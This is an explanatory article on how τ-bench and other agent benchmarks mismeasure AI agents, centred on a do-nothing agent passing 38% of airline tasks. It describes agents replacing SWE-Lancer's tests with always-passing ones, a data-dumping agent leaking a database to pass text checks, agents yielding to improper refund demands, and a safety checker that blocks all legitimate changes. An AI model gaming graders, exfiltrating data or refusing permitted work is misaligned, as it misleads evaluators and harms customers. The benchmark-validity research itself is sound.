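# The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks

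## What is τ-bench, and how does it decide that an agent has passed?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that a program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents for customer service. They cited this as one of several examples of tests that mismeasure what AI agents can do.

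An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can also use software to do things such as look up a record or cancel a booking. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, used to compare models. Many older benchmarks consist of questions, and the grader only has to compare the model's answer with a stored one. In an agentic benchmark, the AI system must complete a task by taking actions, and the grade depends on the outcome. Zhu and colleagues point out that these outcomes are harder to check because they come as free text, program code or edited files.

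τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, here short for "tool-agent-user") is an agentic benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* (2024), and the conference version of their paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their complaint about existing tests was that the agent received all the information at the start and had no house rules to follow. A real service agent has to draw the facts out of a customer over several turns, and it works for a company that has rules about refunds. The benchmark caught on quickly. Sierra later pointed to research groups that had carried the design over to medicine, and to Anthropic, which used τ-bench scores to show the progress of its Claude models.

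### The customer, the policy and the database

Each task is a conversation between the agent under test and a simulated customer. A second language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, plays the customer from a short instruction that gives a name, a request and some preferences. The agent never sees this instruction. The agent has a policy document of airline or shop rules that it must follow, and tools for working with the company's database. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

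The tools are small functions. To cancel a booking, the agent calls the cancellation tool with a reservation number, and the software changes the record and returns the result. A tool call that changes the database is a write action, while other calls only read from it. The agent can access the data only through these tools, so it has to look up a customer's ticket to find out what type it is. Grading starts after the simulated customer ends the conversation with a stop signal.

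Yao and colleagues built two versions, one for an airline and one for an online shop.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 |
| Database | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders |
| Tools that write | 6 | 7 |
| Other tools | 7 | 8 |

τ-bench uses a small set of carefully made tasks, which researchers can run many times, instead of a large set of rougher ones. Each airline task is therefore worth two percentage points of the airline score.

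The software enforces only some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the software doesn't enforce the baggage allowance, which depends on the customer's membership status and cabin class, so the agent has to fill in how many bags the customer should pay for. This was deliberate, since human staff can make the same mistakes. The airline policy is the harder of the two, with special conditions on combining payment methods, checking bags, and changing or cancelling flights.

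### The grade, step by step

Every task has an answer key, which the agent cannot see. It holds the write actions that make up the correct outcome and, for some tasks, pieces of text that the customer needs to hear. From these the grader computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The grader sets r_action to 1 if the database at the end of the conversation is identical to the one the answer key's write actions would produce, and to 0 otherwise. It then searches the agent's messages to the customer for each required piece of text, and sets r_output to 1 if it finds them all and 0 otherwise. Because the two factors multiply, the agent passes only when both are 1.

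In an ordinary retail task, for example, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The shop's policy allows a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose. The answer key contains one write action, the return of the bottle, with the right order number, item number and credit card. It also contains two required texts, "54.04" and "41.64". The first is the price of the bottle, and the second is presumably the saving on the exchange, since Davis asks for both figures and the return saves more.

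To pass, an agent has to find the order, work out both savings, tell Davis both numbers and carry out the return. If it makes the correct return but mentions only the bottle's price, r_action is 1, r_output is 0, and the agent fails. It also fails if it quotes both figures correctly but processes the exchange, because r_action is then 0. The search for the figures is literal, so "$54.04" counts but "about 54 dollars" does not. The grade doesn't depend on how the agent gets there, such as how many times it looks up the order or how polite it is.

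τ-bench ignores the agent's route partly by design. The simulated customer words its messages differently in every run, so two conversations about the same return can look quite different, and a grader that compared transcripts with a reference conversation would fail good agents over their phrasing. The correct final database stays the same throughout. Sierra also stressed in *𝜏-Bench*, the post that announced the benchmark, that this kind of grading is fast and objective and needs neither human judges nor another language model to read the conversations. Checking the database also means that an agent gains nothing on the first factor by merely announcing success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent may tell a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

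The method depends on each task having exactly one correct final database, and Yao and colleagues put most of their checking into this. They wrote a customer instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, removed whatever was ambiguous and repeated these steps. For the retail tasks, they then ran more than 40 trials each and inspected every task that the agent rarely or never passed. This kind of check finds tasks that are unfairly hard but would not flag one that is too easy to pass. Errors also remained, at least in the airline tasks. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks.

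Yao and colleagues also acknowledged that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation. In their example, an agent processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. The database still ends up correct, so the agent passes. The researchers defended the grade as fast and faithful, and added that it was already demanding for the models of the time, which failed more than half of the airline tasks. But while low scores show that agents which attempt the tasks often go wrong, they are little evidence of whether the passes were earned.

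An agent can also do the right thing without passing, so a pass isn't strictly necessary for success. This can happen when the answer key is wrong or when the agent finds a good solution that isn't in the key. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model used it to find the customer a better solution than the one in the key, but failed the task as written.

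### Why some tasks should end in a refusal

An airline's customer service agent has to refuse some requests. The policy in τ-bench therefore tells the agent to deny requests that break the rules, and some of the simulated customers make such requests. Zhu and colleagues describe one who asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the booking and decline if the ticket is non-refundable. Zhu and colleagues call such tasks "intentionally impossible". The customer's request is impossible to grant, but the agent can still complete the task by recognising that it should refuse.

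Without tasks that call for a refusal, the policy would hardly matter. An agent that granted every request would do well on a test in which every request deserved granting, but it would lose the airline money. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because developers who test only one side end up with agents that lean to that side. Refusals also test a real weakness. When Sierra reviewed the failures of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found that following the written rules was one of the main difficulties. If an agent issues a refund that the airline does not owe, that write action makes the final database differ from the correct one, and the agent fails.

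An agent may have to refuse a request but still be able to help the customer. In an airline example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent has to reject the change because the booking is in basic economy, which it may not modify. But the customer booked 21 hours earlier, and the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent can offer to cancel the flight and book a new one. Those actions change the database, so there is a specific result to grade.

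When the agent should only refuse, the answer key has no write actions. The correct final database is the one the task began with, so r_action is 1 for any agent that leaves the data unchanged. Some of these answer keys also have no required text, probably because an agent can word a refusal in many ways, which makes it harder to search for than a price. In those cases, r_output is automatically 1. A no-change task is one whose answer key leaves the database unchanged and requires no text.

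### One attempt or many: pass^k and pass@k

The reward r grades a single conversation. Results vary from one run to the next because the language models playing the agent and the customer choose their words partly at random. The main τ-bench score is the average reward over all tasks, or roughly the chance of passing on one attempt. To measure reliability as well, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks.

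The older measure, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them all and keep one that works. It suits customer service less well, because a customer with a cancelled flight gets one conversation, and the company wants that conversation to go well for every customer with the same problem.

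The two measures are equal when k = 1 and diverge as k grows. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its pass^3, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row, is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Its pass@3 is 1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), or about 98%.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate, so researchers run each task n times and count the c successes. They then estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

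pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent passes a task in three runs out of four, there are six pairs of runs, three of which contain only successes. The estimate of pass^2 for that task is therefore 3/6, or 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

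Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, two agents with the same score on a single attempt can have different scores over several. Suppose there are two tasks, and one agent always passes one and never the other, while a second agent passes each half the time. Both score 50% on a single attempt, but over three attempts the first agent still has a pass^3 of 50%, while the second drops to 12.5%. A steep fall as k rises is thus a sign of inconsistency. Yao and colleagues saw such a fall in the retail tasks, where the GPT-4o agent went from about 61% on one attempt to about 25% on eight. An agent that does exactly the same thing in every run, whatever the customer writes, passes a given task every time or never, so its pass^k stays the same as k rises and always equals its pass@k.

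## What did Zhu and colleagues find, and how?

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench's grading by running two agents that could not serve a customer. The do-nothing agent ends each task immediately, without reading or changing any records or writing anything. The data-dumping agent, which the researchers call a "spamming agent", copies out the contents of the database regardless of what the customer wants. Under a sound grading method, both would score zero or close to it.

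### How silence passes a refund request

Zhu and colleagues explain the do-nothing result with the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking and declines. The do-nothing agent skips the lookup and also leaves the database unchanged. The answer key for this no-change task contains no write action and no required text, so r_action and r_output are both 1 and the agent passes.

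In the slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu shows the two routes side by side and labels the reasoned refusal a "true success" and the silence a "false success". Both get the same grade. An agent would pass even if it told this customer that the refund was on its way and then did nothing, because on a task like this the grader checks only the database.

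### What the two agents scored

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 38% (19 tasks) | 6.0% (about 7 tasks) |
| Data-dumping agent | 40% (20 tasks) | 9.6% (11 tasks) |

Zhu and colleagues report the percentages, and the task counts are calculated from them and the size of each set. Both agents behave identically in every run, so each score is the same for pass^k and pass@k at any k, and the researchers gave no error bars. Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published the code for both experiments in its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, so anyone can rerun them.

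The do-nothing agent passes a larger share of airline tasks than retail tasks because it can pass only when the answer key calls for no change, and few retail tasks do. Most retail customers want a return, an exchange or some other change that the agent should make.

The data-dumping agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes, because it also leaves the database unchanged. It passes one more airline task and about four more retail tasks, which require no write action but do require the agent to give the customer a particular piece of text. The grader checks only whether that text appears in the reply, so the agent can pass by sending a copy of the whole database, which would be a serious data breach at a real airline. Zhu and colleagues give "4" as an example of a required text, and the database almost certainly contains a 4 somewhere.

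Dumping data doesn't help when the task also requires a change, which is why the data-dumping agent gains so little. Mei Davis, the retail customer with the water bottle, needs two figures and a return. Even if both figures turned up in the dump, the agent would not have made the return, so r_action would be 0 and the agent would fail. Zhu and colleagues list the two results as separate findings, one "overestimating performance by 38%" and the other by 40%, but 19 of the 20 airline tasks are the same.

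*Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders for agent tasks, later found the same weakness in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, by a different method. It took the reference solution of each of 146 airline and banking tasks, generated variants such as near-misses and an empty run, and checked which ones the official grader accepted. On 24 tasks, all in the airline part, the reference solution never changes the database, so the empty run passes the database comparison. τ²-bench can apply other checks as well, so a do-nothing agent would not necessarily pass all 24 tasks.

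### Did the designers intend all 19 tasks as refusals?

Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as "intentionally unsolvable tasks" in the main text, and as tasks that do not change the database and require no text in the appendix. Only the appendix's description matters for the score, because the do-nothing agent passes every task whose answer key fits it, whether or not the task was meant to be unsolvable.

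The two descriptions can cover different tasks. Some requests are impossible to grant but still require action. For the change to a San Francisco flight, the agent should cancel and rebook, so an agent that does nothing fails. In another task, a customer might ask only for information that the agent could easily give. If the task's author listed no required text, an agent that does nothing would still pass.

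A task can also be impossible by mistake. Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, keeps a reduced set of the airline tasks, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The tasks it left out include some with dates in the past, which made the customer's request impossible. The do-nothing agent would also pass any of these tasks whose answer key had no write action and no text.

Zhu and colleagues don't list all 19 tasks, but their examples are requests about non-refundable tickets. Most of the tasks were probably designed to require a refusal, given how many restrictions the airline's policy places on changes and cancellations. However, the experiment shows only that an agent can pass these tasks by doing nothing.

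### Is the fault in the tasks or in the grading?

Zhu and colleagues sort the flaws of benchmarks into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows that the agent did the task. A score is trustworthy only if the benchmark has both.

Their introduction presents τ-bench as an example of failed task validity, because the do-nothing agent passes "without knowledge of airline-ticketing rules". Zhu does the same in the slides. But when the researchers scored τ-bench item by item, they gave it full marks on all ten checks for task validity and recorded the flaw under outcome validity. τ-bench fails check O.b.3, which requires a required text to be hard to guess, and check O.g.3, which requires the correct final state to be too complex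 to reach by a trivial change. The project's website, UIUC Kang Lab's *agentic benchmarks*, therefore lists scores of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity.

Some of those full marks seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. τ-bench passes check T.8, which covers whether every task is solvable, on the grounds that its designers had verified this, but the main text describes 38% of the airline tasks as unsolvable. Check T.10 covers weaknesses in the implementation. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, loses the point because a do-nothing agent can pass some of its tasks, yet τ-bench gets it despite having the same problem on a larger scale.

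Which label is right depends on what it means to complete the refund task. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, the silent agent completed it, so the grade is correct and the fault is that the task takes no ability. If the task is to check the booking and give the customer a justified refusal, the silent agent failed and the grade is wrong. This second, outcome reading fits better because τ-bench is a test of serving customers, and it agrees with Zhu's label of "false success". The remedy also differs, since the refund request can stay in the benchmark but the grader has to check more than the database.

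UIUC Kang Lab also applies its labels loosely to OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. It lists a flaw there under task validity, but describes an agent failing the evaluation after doing the task correctly. By the researchers' own definitions, that is a failure of outcome validity.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The τ-bench experiments were part of a larger project. Zhu and colleagues collected 78 benchmarks from the announcements and technical reports of eight AI companies, covering January 2024 to March 2025, and from academic award winners. They then selected 17 agentic benchmarks from the collection. They combined good practices and known faults from these 17 with advice from fields such as software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks to create the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), which has 43 items in three parts.

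Ten items concern task validity, such as whether leftover data from one task could affect the next and whether the agent could access the correct answers. Twenty concern outcome validity, and the grading method determines which of them apply. A benchmark that runs tests on code is checked against different items from one that compares databases. The other 13 concern reporting, such as whether the developers published the code, gave confidence intervals and explained how known flaws affect the scores.

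The researchers then applied the list to ten of the 17 benchmarks, all with open-source data, and gave each one a point for every item it satisfied. The table shows how many items each benchmark missed.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serves customers | 0 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in software | 0 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 9 of 13 |
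| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | 2 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 13 |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics processors | 2 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 13 |
| BIRD | Turns questions into database queries | 4 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 13 |
| Cybench | Solves security challenges | 0 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 13 |
| MLE-bench | Builds machine-learning models | 1 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 13 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 4 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 13 |
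| WebArena | Carries out tasks on websites | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 2 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 13 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks missed at least one item on task validity, seven missed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. τ-bench is not among the seven with a task-validity problem, even though the paper uses it as its introductory example of one.

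These counts show how common the flaws are but not how serious. MLE-bench is among the seven benchmarks with task-validity flaws only because its instructions omit the versions of some software tools. SWE-Lancer is also among the seven, and it lets an agent get a perfect score without doing any of the work. Daniel Kang, the paper's last-named author, wrote in the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that eight of the ten benchmarks had "severe issues". By the paper's item scores, nine of the ten, all but Cybench, missed at least one validity check, but the researchers did not grade the misses by severity.

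The ten benchmarks also come from the set the researchers used to write the checklist. They name τ-bench as one of the sources of O.b.3 and O.g.3, the items under which it loses points for rewarding an agent that does nothing. Seven out of ten is therefore not an estimate of how often benchmarks in general are flawed, though using known mistakes is a sensible way to write a checklist meant to prevent them from recurring.

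Under item R.13, the one most relevant to the do-nothing agent, developers should publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, next to the scores of real ones. Zhu and colleagues again cite τ-bench as the source of this lesson. The test takes almost no compute, because an agent that ends every task immediately needs no language model. Readers can then see that a score of 40% means much less on the airline tasks, where doing nothing scores 38%, than on the retail tasks, where it scores 6%. In a model report that Zhu and colleagues drafted for BIRD, the do-nothing agent scores 0%, which they take as a sign that the grading works.

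Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA met R.13, and it did so with a search engine, which the researchers accepted as a trivial agent. Eight of the ten gave no guidance on interpreting scores in light of known flaws. A do-nothing agent can expose tasks that reward inaction, but it would not have exposed the five extra tasks that the data-dumping agent passed, and it can't identify tasks that are unfairly hard.

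### Errors in other benchmarks, in both directions

The largest overestimate was in SWE-Lancer. The agent could access the grading files and replace the tests with ones that always pass, so it scored 100% without solving any task.

KernelBench's grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so faulty programs passed. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs produced by the company Sakana AI and estimated that the grader had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The summary of Kang's talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) instead gives 31% as the share of passing programs that were wrong. The two figures agree only if the grader passed every program in the sample. If it passed half, and 31% of those were wrong, the score would be about 16 points too high.

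WebArena overestimated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 points. Its graders accepted answers that buried the correct text in irrelevant material, and for some tasks they accepted an empty reply. In another case, an agent gave the two legs of a journey as 45 and 8 minutes, and the language model acting as judge marked this correct, although the legs add up to 53 minutes and the right total was 63.

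OSWorld, by contrast, scored agents too low. Some of its tasks use live websites, and the grader looks for particular elements on the page. After the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the loss is that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed all of them.

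The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark then still in development that Zhu had helped to build. It tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader counted a trace of an attempt as proof that the attack had worked, which raised scores by 32.5 points. For another, agents could trigger the success signal without carrying out the attack, and fixing this lowered success rates by 10%. The 33% improvement in the paper's abstract appears to be the 32.5 points, rounded up.

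The number of faulty tasks in a benchmark and the error in a real agent's score need to be measured separately. Earlier work by Zhu, Kang and two colleagues found that agents could pass about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with code that did not fix the bug, but Zhu and colleagues say this inflated agents' performance by only about 2%. For τ-bench, they measured the share of tasks that a trivial agent passes, but reported no estimate of how much the faulty tasks inflated real agents' scores.

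### What "up to 100% in relative terms" means

Zhu and colleagues write in the abstract that flaws like those in τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified can make agents look better or worse than they are by "up to 100% in relative terms". They repeat the phrase in the introduction and conclusion, and they kept it in the version published in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They never state what the error is relative to, and they don't tie the figure to a particular benchmark.

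A relative error is the difference between two scores divided by one of them. If the reported score is s and the true score is t, there are two ways to express an overestimate:

relative to the true score: (s − t) / t

relative to the reported score: (s − t) / s

The 100% figure most likely comes from SWE-Lancer. The researchers list the figure among the results of assessing the ten benchmarks, which rules out CVE-Bench, and SWE-Lancer is the one where an agent could score 100% without solving anything. In that case, the reported score s is 100 and the true score t is 0. Dividing the error by the true score would mean dividing by zero, but dividing it by the reported score gives (100 − 0) / 100, or 100%. The researchers therefore probably divided by the reported score.

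On that definition, however, the figure is not very informative. Any score that an agent earns without doing any of the work is overestimated by 100%, however small it is. This is true of the do-nothing agent's 38% in the airline, since (38 − 0) / 38 is 1, and of its 6% in the shop. Zhu and colleagues identify no published score among the ten benchmarks that was twice as high as it should have been, although a reader could easily take the phrase that way. Such a score would have a 100% error relative to the true score.

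## Were real agents' scores inflated by 38 points?

We can't correct other agents' airline scores by subtracting 38 points, because an agent that tries to help the customer can fail tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. An agent that scored 56%, for example, may have earned more than 18%. To know how far a real agent's score was inflated, we need to know how many no-change tasks it passed and how many of those passes it earned.

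### Silence compared with the models of 2024

The do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks is higher than any of the first published scores, which Yao and colleagues obtained by running twelve models in 2024. GPT-4o did best at 35.2%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 34.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 10.8%. On the retail tasks, the do-nothing agent scores 6%, which is lower than all twelve models. The lowest-scoring model there, Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 14.8%.

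Later models did better on a single attempt. On the leaderboard that Yao and colleagues kept with the benchmark's code, the do-nothing agent would rank third on pass^1 but first on every measure that requires repeated success.

| Airline tasks | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
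| Do-nothing agent | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Newer models have long replaced the ones in the table, but the scores show that a reader in 2024 could not tell from an airline score of 35% or 40% whether an agent was useful.

### One score made of two pass rates

The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, which are the no-change tasks, and fails the other 31. Any agent's score s can be split the same way:

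s = 0.38a + 0.62b

Here a is the share of the no-change tasks that the agent passes, and b is its share of the others. The do-nothing agent has a = 1 and b = 0. Now let e be the share of the no-change tasks that an agent passes by properly refusing, after checking the booking and the rules. The inflation is then:

inflation = 0.38 × (a − e)

An agent's score is inflated by 38 points only if the agent passes every no-change task and deserves none of those passes. The inflation cannot exceed the agent's total score, so GPT-4o's 35.2% cannot have been inflated by 38 points.

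An experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that *a* can be low. They removed the airline's policy from GPT-4o's instructions and ran the tasks again. Its score fell from 33.2% (slightly lower than in their main results) to 10.8%. Even if every remaining pass came from a no-change task, 0.38*a* would be only 0.108, so *a* was at most 28%. This assumes that the tasks were the same as those Zhu and colleagues used a year later. Without the policy, GPT-4o therefore failed at least 72% of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, presumably because it granted requests it should have refused.

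In retail, where the rules are closer to common sense, removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 points. On the airline tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 1.2 points, and Yao and colleagues concluded that it could not use the complicated rules even when it had them. Its score of 10.8% with the policy means that a is again at most 28%. Ignorance of the rules is therefore not enough to score 38%, because the agent also has to refrain from acting.

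For higher scores, the equation gives a minimum for b. Princeton's HAL leaderboard, on its page *TAU-bench Airline*, lists 26 runs on the original tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lead with 56%, or 28 tasks. At most 19 of these can be no-change tasks, so each model passed at least nine of the other 31, or 29%. In general:

b ≥ (s − 0.38) / 0.62

The formula resembles the correction for guessing in a multiple-choice exam, but it gives a minimum rather than a corrected score because it assumes that the agent passed all 19 no-change tasks. If o4-mini passed only ten of them, it passed 18 of the other tasks, or 58%, twice the minimum. For GPT-4o's 35.2%, the formula gives −4.5%, an impossible score that results from GPT-4o failing some no-change tasks. The formula also gives no credit for refusals, although some may have been properly reasoned.

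Half of the 26 HAL runs scored below 38%, and weak models are only part of the reason. Five of those 13 runs used models that scored above 38% in another run. Eleven models, counting different reasoning settings separately, appear twice on the list, with different costs and often very different scores. For example, o4-mini with high reasoning scored 56% in one run and 18% in the other. According to a note on the page, all results came from τ-bench's own tool-calling agent, but the pairs suggest that the models were run in two set-ups with different prompts and tools. The second is probably HAL's general-purpose agent.

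Those low runs still show that real agents do not automatically gain 38 points. The lowest-scoring run, which used DeepSeek R1, passed five tasks in total, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 that an agent passes by doing nothing.

### How often do agents pass the tasks that call for a refusal?

The best direct measurements come from τ²-bench, whose airline part also has 50 tasks. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026; this is Seongjae Kang of the South Korean university KAIST, not Daniel Kang) divides them into 24 tasks where the agent must refuse and 26 where it must make a change. Without any added safeguard, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 86.5% of the refusal tasks on a single attempt, 43.3% of the change tasks and 64.0% overall.

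If a do-nothing agent passed all 24 refusal tasks, or 48% of the total, the formula would give a minimum for b of (0.64 − 0.48) / 0.52, or 31%. The real value was 43%, the share of change tasks that GPT-5.4 passed. Subtracting the full 48 points from its score would give 16%, which is even further from the real value.

Refusals nevertheless account for about 42 of GPT-5.4's 64 points, so it matters whether the agent had a good reason to refuse. The pass rates alone don't show this.

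*PolicyGuard*, by the same researchers (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), reports how often four models without a safeguard passed a task in all four attempts.

| pass^4 on τ²-bench airline | Refusal tasks (24) | Change tasks (26) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 23.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 19.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.5% | 3.8% | 20.0% |

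All four did better on refusals than on changes, but GPT-5.4-mini could not pass even the refusals reliably.

On another benchmark, a real agent got most of its score from tasks that required no action. *WorkBench* (2024) tests agents on office tasks such as scheduling meetings, and 122 of its 690 tasks require no action because a condition in the request isn't met. An agent built on GPT-4 passed 75% of these and 36% of the rest. A much weaker agent passed 77% of the no-action tasks but only 2% of the others, so nearly 14 points of its 16% overall score came from doing nothing. It would be reasonable to suspect that this agent's points were unearned, but that suspicion doesn't extend to agents that fail by doing too much.

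Some airline agents do grant requests that are against policy. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 13 models on the original τ-bench. They looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids, and used a language model to find conversations where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar overall pass^5 scores. Refusal tasks can therefore distinguish agents that stick to the policy from agents that don't, even though an agent that does nothing also passes them.

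### What a pass on a no-change task leaves open

A real agent may pass a no-change task because it reasoned that it should refuse the request, but also because it misunderstood the request or its tools stopped working before it could change anything. Estimating e would require reading the conversations.

The problem is worse with pass^k, because agents that attempt difficult changes sometimes get one wrong, a risk the do-nothing agent never takes. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 2024 leaderboard therefore grows from 5 points on pass^2 to 15 on pass^4.

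An experiment in *PolicyGuard* accidentally produced something close to a do-nothing agent. The method adds a second model that checks every write action against the policy before it takes effect. When Kang and colleagues hid the customer's conversation from this checker, it could no longer tell whether the customer had confirmed a change, and the agent failed all 104 attempts at the 26 change tasks. But the agent passed 99% of its attempts at the refusal tasks, and it passed 23 of those 24 tasks on all four attempts.

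That gives it a pass^4 of 23 out of 50, or 46%. GPT-5.4 without a checker had the same pass^4, from 18 refusal tasks and five change tasks. An airline would hardly consider the two agents equally good, since the first never completed a requested change. Their single-attempt scores do differ clearly, at about 48% and 64%.

A less extreme safeguard had a similar effect. ToolGuard uses fixed code checks to block write actions that appear to break the rules. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, it lowered GPT-5.4's single-attempt score from 64.0% to 57.5%, because the agent completed only half as many changes, but it raised pass^4 from 46% to 52%. Fewer improper changes benefit an airline, but pass^4 doesn't measure how many legitimate customers went without help.

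On tasks that require action, agents can also pass without following the procedure. For τ²-bench's telecom tasks, two of the researchers listed the steps the policy requires, such as identifying the customer and diagnosing the fault before trying a repair. Only 35% of GPT-5.4's passing runs met every requirement. Unearned passes can therefore make b too high as well.

### Faulty tasks that lowered scores

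The airline tasks also contained errors that lowered agents' scores. A group at Amazon reviewed the answer keys and listed 24 airline tasks that needed correction (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*). They estimated that the faults capped airline scores at roughly 70%, against 92% for retail. If no agent could pass any of the 24, the cap would be 52%, so agents can presumably pass some of them anyway. For example, some keys accept only one of several valid results, and an agent may happen to choose that one.

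In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails, as does one that stays silent. The audit lists four answer keys that contain write actions when the agent should make none.

Four other keys have the opposite fault. They contain no write action even though the agent should make a change, such as moving a customer's flights to other dates. If these keys also require no text, an agent that does nothing passes and one that makes the correct change fails. One correction is debatable. The customer says the airline already approved a cancellation by phone, and the corrected key has the agent cancel, but the original task may have been meant to test whether an agent would accept an unverified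 claim.

Yao and colleagues had looked for such problems on a smaller scale. They read 50 failed airline conversations with GPT-4o and blamed the agent for 98% of the failures and the simulated customer for the rest. But they were comparing ways of simulating the customer, so they had no separate category for a wrong answer key.

Cuadron and colleagues also measured how strongly write actions affect the result. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer write actions the agent made than a successful reference run, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating such counts to the odds of success. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing write action cut the odds of passing by 87% for GPT-5, 91% for the Chinese model Qwen3-Thinking and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. If Claude Sonnet 4 had an even chance of passing, one such action would reduce it to about 4%. An extra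 or missing read action cut the odds by at most 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for the airline and 96% for retail, but its results show the two figures the other way round.)

The grading partly explains the size of the effect, because the grader compares databases and only write actions change them. The regression also combines extra actions with missing ones, so it can't show how often agents failed no-change tasks by acting.

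Scores rise when researchers remove the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. The average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% on all the tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so they averaged 1.6% on the faulty ones. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 tasks, and its 13 agents score between 32.1% and 83.1%. On Princeton's list for all 50 tasks, scores range from 21.3% to 58.8%. If both lists cover the same 13 agents, their average rose from 44% to 62%.

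These increases probably overstate how far the original benchmark underrated agents. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and they instructed their automated check to skip any run that had passed. A search like this finds unfairly hard tasks but misses ones that are too easy.

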